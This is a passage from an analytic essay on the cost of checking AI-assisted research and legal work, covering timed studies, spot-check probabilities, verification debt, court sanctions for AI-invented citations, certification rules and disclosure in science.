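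Hours alone also don't measure the full burden of checking. eDiscovery Today's *Verification-Value Paradox* (2026) describes checking as requiring skill and ethical attention as well as time. If a tool saves nine hours of a junior lawyer's time at £100 an hour but requires four hours of a partner's time at £300 an hour, the firm saves five hours but spends £300 more.

### Studies that counted checking time

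The best evidence from law comes from a task where the answer is somewhere in the file. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studies debt cases in Los Angeles. If the person sued doesn't respond, the company that bought the debt can ask for a default judgment, and court staff must check that its paperwork meets the legal requirements. The researchers built a tool that judges whether each requirement is met and shows the supporting quotations or tables from the file.

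The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to work with or without the tool. Each student had up to ten minutes to review each of 12 cases, which averaged about 55 pages. Students with the tool took 25.9% less time per requirement, including the time they spent checking its recommendations. This saved about a minute and a half per case across the seven requirements. Students with the tool were also more accurate, by 5.3 percentage points. They caught most of the tool's mistakes but accepted some that students working alone avoided.

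The time saved varied by requirement. Students saved 34% when checking the date of the last payment, which meant searching several pages for a fact. They saved 18% when tracing who had owned the debt, which required more reasoning, and that difference could be due to chance. Worledge and colleagues suggest that AI helps most when people can verify an answer faster than they can produce one. They also cite a 2024 experiment with 206 law students in which highlighting passages in legal complaints reduced time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone saved no time.

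Court staff have more practice than these students but spend only about four minutes on each case. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented it. If people already do a job too quickly, AI may be more useful for reducing errors than for saving time.

Several studies of evidence reviews have timed data extraction, a step at which the reviewer already has the right paper. *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* reports that the software took 26.6 seconds per study. Human review brought the total to just under 14 minutes, which was 22 minutes less than extraction by people alone. Timing only the software would have missed nearly all of the work. *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* reports a test with only two researchers,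 in which correcting AI extractions took 83 seconds per task, compared with 114 seconds for working unaided. Accuracy was 85% with AI and 80% without it.

*Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* (Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with five experienced reviewers and 20 tasks. The reviewers took an average of 27.5 minutes per paper with AI summaries and 34.5 without. After statistical adjustment, the saving was 7.9 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 1.5 minutes to a saving of 17.3. All answers were accurate in both groups. The researchers don't report how closely the reviewers compared the summaries with the papers, so some of the apparent saving may come from reading less.

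*AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025) timed a whole policy review. In early 2024, two junior researchers at the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organisation, separately reviewed how new technology affects UK growth, one with AI tools and one without.

| Phase | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finding studies | 23 | 16 |
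| Selecting studies | 10 | 14 |
| Analysing them | 34 | 15 |
| Writing the synthesis | 32.5 | 18.5 |
| Revising the draft | 18.25 | 27 |
| Total | 117.75 | 90.5 |

The AI-assisted researcher had saved 36 hours (36%) before revisions but only about 27 hours (23%) by the end, because the government departments that had asked for the reviews thought the AI-assisted draft was weaker. Egan and colleagues call the comparison a case study because differences between the two researchers could explain much of the result.

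Only four studies appeared in both reviews, while 18 appeared only in the AI-assisted review and 16 only in the other. AI can therefore lead a researcher to sources that a colleague would miss, though two people working without AI might also have chosen very different studies. For an important decision, combining the two lists would be safer than replacing the human search with the AI one.

In another government example, the checking took about eleven times as long as the AI's work. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* describes a tool that sorted more than 50,000 responses to a consultation on water regulation into themes. The tool took about two hours and cost £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. That is less than two seconds per response, so they can't have read them all. The saving was probably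 still large, but it depended on not checking everything.

### What a spot check can show

A reader can save time by checking only a random sample of citations. Suppose 14 of the 60 citations in a brief are false, as in Feldman's filing in the Flycatcher case, and a colleague checks five at random. The chance that all five are sound is

46/60 × 45/59 × 44/58 × 43/57 × 42/56 ≈ 25%

so she has about a 75% chance of finding at least one false citation. If only one of the 60 is false, her chance of finding it is 5/60, or about 8%.

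| Citations checked | 14 false | 3 false | 1 false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 23% | 8% |
| 10 | 95% | 43% | 17% |
| 20 | More than 99% | 71% | 33% |
| 30 | More than 99% | 88% | 50% |
| 57 | 100% | More than 99% | 95% |

These figures assume she recognises every false citation she opens. If she recognises only 70% of them, her chance of catching a single false citation with five checks falls to about 6%.

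Checking five citations at ten minutes each takes less than an hour and will often expose a careless draft. If she finds an invented case, she can return the brief without spending another nine hours on it. But if all five are sound, she has learned little about whether one of the other 55 is false. In a court filing, one false case can mislead the judge and lead to a penalty, so the lawyer still has to check them all.

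Checking a sample works better when errors can average out. If the consultation tool put a few hundred of the 50,000 responses under the wrong theme, the share supporting each proposal would barely change. Reviewers can estimate the error rate from a sample well enough to judge whether those shares are reliable.

A lawyer might also check less if she knew how often a tool failed. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in 2024, permits less verification when earlier testing gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". Williams objects that the necessary evidence doesn't exist. A lawyer who has tested a tool on short documents doesn't know how it will perform on long ones, and the supplier may change the model after her test. Without error rates for her task, she has to check everything, accept a risk of unknown size, work without the tool, or use it only for parts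 she can check easily.

Lotz and Wenzel similarly compare research agents with laboratory analysers. A laboratory tests an analyser against known samples and then doesn't recheck every result, because the machine always does the same task. A research agent gets a different task each time, so a good result on one question is weaker evidence about the next.

A reader with limited time should start with the claims that would do the most damage if they were wrong. In the tutoring briefing, she would check the claimed gain in scores and the cost per pupil before the background facts about schools, because the spending decision depends on them. She should also prioritize claims whose errors nobody is likely to catch later. In a 60-citation report, she could spend 20 minutes on each of the 12 most important citations and three minutes on each of the other 48. That would take 6.4 hours, compared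 with ten hours if she spent ten minutes on every citation, and would double the time spent on the important ones.

### Verification debt

Skipping a check may only pass the work to someone else. In *Managing Verification Debt*, Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) define verification debt as the checking people still have to do before they can rely on a claim, method or result. Delaying a check doesn't create debt until someone uses the unchecked claim, which may be true, to support another claim or a decision.

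For example, an official could note the 12% gain from tutoring as something to look into without creating any debt. But if she used it to estimate how many pupils would pass their exams, and a colleague used that estimate to set a budget, both calculations would depend on the unchecked figure. Checking it first might have taken ten minutes. Correcting it later would mean finding and redoing both calculations, and people may have forgotten where the figure came from.

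Celik and Al-Hashimi give an example from mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated manuscripts at different stages of verification, while mathematicians were still working through a long proof it had announced the month before. Some of the manuscripts were later revised or withdrawn. Peer reviewers face a similar burden when authors submit work they haven't checked. This saves the authors time but may increase the total time spent, because a reviewer has to reconstruct steps the authors could have explained.

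Celik and Al-Hashimi recommend recording how claims depend on one another and setting decision gates, where work stops until someone has examined the claims that the next step needs. A named person may let the work continue with some claims unchecked, but must explicitly accept the risk. They don't want researchers to verify everything, because that would halt research. They also acknowledge that keeping the record takes time and that a recorded check may have been superficial. For a short briefing, a list of unchecked claims would probably be enough.

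### Missing measurements

*How Much Time Does Artificial Intelligence Really Save in Evidence Synthesis?* found 56 studies of time or workload saved in literature reviews, but could not combine their results statistically because the reporting varied too much. Some projects don't record hours at all. Avis, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools*, tried AI tools on 19 research products for the UK foreign office. Of the researchers' comments on speed, 44% were positive and 6% negative, but these comments don't show whether the finished reports took fewer hours.

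None of these studies measured how long it takes to check every claim in a report from a current deep research agent, replace the bad sources and search for missing ones. To settle the dispute, researchers would have to give lawyers, reviewers and officials real assignments and decide at random who may use AI. Everyone would work to the same standard and log the time spent on instructions, reading, corrections and searches for omissions, including senior colleagues' time. Independent specialists would then look for remaining errors without knowing which reports were prepared with AI.

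If the standard deviation of the hours per assignment were about 40% of the average, the researchers would need about 63 assignments in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% saving. They should also follow some reports for several months and count the hours that later readers spend correcting them. If the AI-assisted reports took less time overall and contained no more errors, Yuvaraj's hypothesis would be wrong for that kind of work. If they took less time only because people had left more errors in them, he would be largely right.

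## Do penalties, certificates and disclosure change conduct?

Checking takes time, so busy people have a reason to skip it. Those who favor relying on the signer assume that penalties make people careful, while those who favor certificates assume that a form can prompt checks that the threat of a penalty does not. Most of the evidence comes from courts, because judges describe false citations in public decisions.

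### Charlotin's database of court decisions

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches at the business school HEC Paris, started a public database of these decisions in April 2025. It lists cases from around the world in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, and some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and software, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

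The database grew from 149 cases on June 9, 2025 to 690 by mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) puts the total at about 712 at the end of December. The database had 2,184 cases on October 10, 2026, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, and Robert reported 2,334 on November 23.

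Vaquill downloaded the full list in October and counted 1,492 American entries. People without lawyers accounted for 885 of them and lawyers for 587. Entries involving lawyers rose from four in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in about the first nine months of 2026.

### Why a rising count does not show that penalties fail

A penalty works if it lowers the share of AI-assisted filings that contain false citations. The database can't measure that share. The number of decisions it gains in a year is roughly

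*C* = *N* × *e* × *d* × *r*

where *N* is the number of AI-assisted filings, *e* is the share with a false citation, *d* is the share of those that a judge or opponent notices, and *r* is the share of noticed cases that lead to a decision Charlotin finds. Penalties are mainly supposed to reduce *e*. In this invented example, they halve it and the count still nearly triples:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
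|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted filings (*N*) | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Share with a false citation (*e*) | 2% | 1% |
| Share of those noticed (*d*) | 20% | 30% |
| Share of those recorded (*r*) | 50% | 60% |
| Decisions in the database (*C*) | 200 | 540 |

Nobody knows the value of *N*, but it has certainly risen. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* found signs of AI-assisted drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints it examined from Santa Clara County, California, compared with almost none in 2022. The researchers calibrated their method on filings from Charlotin's database and filings written before ChatGPT. Lawyers who use AI carefully may write differently from the people in that database, so the method could miss some of them.

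More people are also suing without a lawyer. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, analysed about 2.8 million federal civil filings and found that the share of plaintiffs representing themselves rose from 11.33% before generative AI became widely available to 16.94% afterwards. AI may not have caused all of that increase, but plaintiffs without lawyers find it hardest to check a citation.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that many false citations go unnoticed, that judges don't mention all the ones they notice, and that most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to search. eDiscovery Today doubted that better identification explains the growth, because people would then have found many more cases from 2023 and 2024 too. This is a good argument against better searching as the main cause, but judges and opposing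 lawyers may still have become more suspicious, since a judge who overlooked an invented case in 2023 left no decision mentioning it for anyone to find.

### The fall in 2026

The count has recently started to fall. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools, and thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered.

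Some of the fall may disappear as he adds older decisions. The four figures for 2026 sum to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. Only about 712 of those were in the database at the end of 2025, so he added roughly a quarter of the 944 later. A similar delay could explain much of the gap between 435 and 376.

The evidence that better models caused the fall is mixed. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 legal drafting requests to eight models that had been the free default in ChatGPT. About 25% of the citations from early models were false. That fell to 1.23% for a version of GPT-4o from mid-2024 but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes a more recent analysis, reported by Nature, that included models from as late as autumn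 2026. The analysis found that new models almost never invented academic sources, but it appeared in a blog post without peer review and did not test citations to court cases.

Errors may also be changing in kind. According to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026), one company's analysis of 3,609 errors found that 53% were invented cases and 26% were misdescriptions of real ones. If models stop inventing cases but still misdescribe real ones, judges will notice fewer errors, and the count of known errors will fall faster than the number of bad filings.

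### Which lawyers and firms

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Stanford policy researcher Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases involving lawyers, using court orders dated from June 2023 to October 2025, and looked up the size of the firms at fault. Of the 129 firms and government offices, 50% were lawyers practising alone and 40% were firms of two to 25 lawyers. The false citations came from the plaintiff's side in 56% of cases and the defendant's in 31%. The AI tool was named in only 34 cases, 18 of which involved a version of ChatGPT.

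These figures don't prove that lawyers in small firms are more careless, because small firms make up much of the American legal profession and would dominate the list even if every lawyer made mistakes at the same rate. Large firms also have junior staff to check briefs and may find more errors before filing. Still, solo lawyers have nobody else to check their work, and fining them doesn't give them a reviewer or access to a legal database.

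### Penalties from a warning to suspension

In 2026, courts have responded to false citations in very different ways.

| Case | Who was at fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Primerica v. Finlayson (Utah) | Lawyer | Warning |
| Gregoire v. BART (California) | Lawyer | $1,000, training, and notice to the client and the bar |
| Ibach v. Stewart (Alabama) | Lawyer | $17,200, a ban on filing and referral for discipline |
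| Lnu v. Blanche (federal appeals court) | Two lawyers | $2,500 each and six months' suspension from that court |
| Payne v. State (Georgia) | Prosecutor | Six months' suspension from the state supreme court |

The largest sum for an American lawyer in Vaquill's count is $110,204.38, including the other side's legal costs, in the Oregon case Couvrette v. Wisnovsky. The median was $3,000 among the 158 entries for lawyers with a sum above $1.

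Most cases end without the large awards that get attention. Langham (2026), writing for Maryland's state bar association, counted 524 American cases from 2025, with 97 monetary sanctions and 59 disciplinary referrals. By late July 2026, there were 668 cases from 2026, with 58 monetary sanctions and 21 referrals. The share with a monetary sanction had fallen from 19% to 9%. Some 2026 cases were probably still open, so the final share will be higher, but there is little sign that punishment has become more certain.

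A $3,000 fine gives a lawyer little reason to check citations. If an unchecked brief has a 20% chance of containing a false citation, and courts notice and punish one in ten of those, the expected fine is 0.2 × 0.1 × $3,000 = $60. Ten hours of checking at $300 an hour would cost $3,000. Most lawyers who check must therefore have other reasons, such as professional pride, fear of losing clients or fear of suspension. Pfefferkorn told Bloomberg Government that it might take a "ruinous" fine to make lawyers pay attention. Random audits that caught half of all false citations would raise the expected fine to $300 without increasing the penalty.

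Courts rarely fine people who represent themselves. In early May 2026, the 45 most recent American entries in Charlotin's database that involved either a private lawyer or a self-represented person covered 18 lawyers and 27 people representing themselves. Nine of the lawyers had a monetary penalty recorded against them, and none of the self-represented people did. Most of those 27 got a warning, though some faced other consequences. An Iowa appeals court, for instance, refused to consider arguments that had no valid authority behind them.

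This difference allows a rough test of whether penalties work. If fines made lawyers more careful, their share of cases should fall relative to that of people who are seldom fined. Lawyers accounted for 42% of the two groups' cases (114 of 274) in Pfefferkorn's data from October 2025, and 40% (587 of 1,472) in Vaquill's count a year later. Penalties may have helped a little, but the change is small and could also come from the growing number of people suing without a lawyer.

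### Repeat offenders

Five of the lawyers in Pfefferkorn's sample appeared in more than one case. They accounted for 12 of the 114 cases, and one of them, a family lawyer, was involved in four within 30 days. A repeat case is evidence against deterrence only if the lawyer filed the second brief after a court had punished the first. The family lawyer may have written all four briefs before a court issued the first order.

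Other cases are harder to excuse. In Flycatcher, Feldman filed another invented case after the judge had warned him. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that a Louisiana lawyer knew a clerk had found fabricated quotations in his first draft, asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations, fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. Masnick, in *ai hallucinations*, describes lawyers for an American campaign group who replaced a brief containing fake cases with a corrected one that contained more.

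The partner who drafted the Chicago Housing Authority filing was a repeat offender too. Another court had sanctioned her for a motion with at least 12 invalid citations, according to Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*.

Some judges now also impose requirements on the particular lawyer or firm. In January 2026 a federal court in Georgia ordered a lawyer to attend six hours of training and to attach to every document he files a sworn statement that he personally checked its citations and quotations. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, imposed a two-year certification requirement on the firm in Lnu v. Blanche. Researchers could compare these lawyers' later filings with those of lawyers who were only fined.

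### Certificates before and after

Before Ontario amended its rule in September 2026, it required lawyers to certify that their authorities were authentic, and its courts still received false quotations. This shows that a certificate doesn't stop every error, but not how many errors it prevented. The old certificate also covered only whether an authority was authentic, not whether it was quoted accurately.

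Pfefferkorn expects that even if every court required lawyers to declare that they understood AI makes mistakes, some would sign and still file false citations, though she thinks wider awareness might reduce the number. Such a declaration is weaker than the Tenth Circuit's certificate, because lawyers can understand the risk without opening the cases they cite.

Florida's certificate dates from June 2026 and the Tenth Circuit's takes effect in January 2027, so researchers can compare filings before and after each. But cases worldwide were already falling when Florida adopted its rule, so a 20% drop there in the following year might have happened without it. Researchers would also need to look at similar courts without a certificate over the same period. The Fifth Circuit is an obvious comparison for the Tenth, because it considered a certificate and rejected it.

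### A fair test

Counting published decisions would still be a poor way to compare the courts, since a new certificate may make judges look harder for false citations and write about them more often. Researchers should instead draw filings at random, whether or not anyone has complained about them, check every citation without knowing which rule applied, and compare the share of filings with at least one false citation. They should also audit some briefs from before 2022, because Liu and colleagues' software found citation errors in those too.

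Suppose 2% of filings contain an invented case and a certificate would halve that. Researchers comparing two courts before and after one of them adopted the certificate would need about 5,400 filings from each court in each period, or 21,600 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If one court instead assigned the certificate at random to half its new cases, about 2,300 filings from each half would be enough. Lawyers with cases in both halves might become more careful in all of them, which would hide part of the effect. Assigning the certificate by law firm would reduce that problem but require a larger sample.

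Software could do the first round of checking. Liu and colleagues' best system reliably found non-existent cases, but caught only 53% of wrong page references and 83% of misrepresented rulings. People would have to confirm each warning and check a sample of the filings that the software passed. A court could use the same audits to test whether penalties change conduct, by telling a random half of firms that it would check some of their briefs and fine them for false citations.

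### Disclosure in science

Leading medical journals have asked authors to disclose AI use since 2023, and fabricated references have become much more common since then. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* describes an audit of 2.47 million biomedical papers, which found that the rate rose from about four fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined about 2.5 million papers from a wider range of fields and estimated 146,932 fabricated references in 2025 alone, while the biomedical audit found 4,046 in three years. The biomedical audit accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar listed its title, so it may have missed fabricated references that other papers had already cited.

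Despite these figures, disclosure may have made a difference, because the rate might have risen even faster without it. Authors have had little to fear. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected biomedical papers and had corrected or retracted the other 1.6%, but never because of the fabricated references, according to Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors*. arXiv has since threatened a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output. If arXiv enforces the ban, researchers can compare later submissions there with submissions to preprint sites that have no such penalty.

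It is also hard to tell how many authors hide their AI use. Rock-Torcivia reports that up to 22% of computer science papers show signs of AI use, based on how often words such as "pivotal" and "delve" appear. This method estimates the share across a large group of papers but can't identify which authors should have disclosed something. Some may have used AI only for copy editing, which certain journals exempt from disclosure. The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac has compiled a separate list of 1,054 examples of suspected undeclared use, but it mostly catches authors who left evidence in their papers, such as the phrase "regenerate response".

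Detectors that judge individual documents make mistakes in both directions. If a detector flags a share *q* of papers, catches a share *s* of those written with AI and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the true share is

*p* = (*q* − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

Suppose 10% of authors disclose AI use and a detector flags 20% of papers. If the detector catches 80% of AI-written papers and wrongly flags 10% of the others, the true share of AI-written papers is (0.20 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10), or about 14%. Fewer than a third of AI users are then hiding it, rather than the half you would get by taking 20% as the true share.

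The answer therefore depends heavily on error rates that may be unknown for the documents in question. Stanford HAI found that one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* criticises researchers for applying the commercial detector Pangram to court filings, relying on a test that included no legal text. It also cites evidence that detectors disproportionately flag non-native English speakers. An editor who punished authors because of a detector's result could wrongly treat these writers as dishonest.

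Disclosure may become less useful as AI spreads. Joe Patrice, an editor at the legal website Above the Law, argues in KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) that lawyers will soon have to label everything they file as AI-assisted. A judge could then no longer use the label to decide which briefs to check.

### Correction and concealment

Suppose a lawyer finds an invented case in her own brief after filing it. If she tells the court, she will be fined $2,000. If she keeps quiet, she has a 30% chance of being caught and fined $5,000, so silence is cheaper, at an average cost of $1,500. Doubling both fines doesn't change this, since silence would cost $3,000 on average and confession $4,000. Confession becomes cheaper if the court doubles only the fine for concealment, or cuts the fine for confession to $1,000.

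Harsh penalties therefore need not encourage concealment, provided that courts treat people who come forward much more gently. Judges say they do. In Lnu v. Blanche, the Ninth Circuit wrote that "lesser sanctions may have been warranted" if the lawyers had disclosed their AI use and apologised when they asked to correct their brief. The Fifth Circuit made a similar comment in Fletcher. But both courts were explaining why they had not been lenient, and lawyers would find it more reassuring to see someone confess and be spared. In January 2026, a federal judge in Florida recommended against penalising a man without a lawyer, partly because he had tried to correct his citations.

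Too much leniency would give lawyers less reason to check their briefs. If an apology always ended the matter, a lawyer could file an unchecked brief, wait for her opponent to find the false cases and then apologize. Courts should reserve the most lenient treatment for people who correct an error before anyone else raises it, and still make them pay for any time the other side lost. The correction also has to be complete. In Couvrette, the fake cases were deleted but the statements of law they had supposedly supported stayed in the brief, and the judge called this a cover-up.
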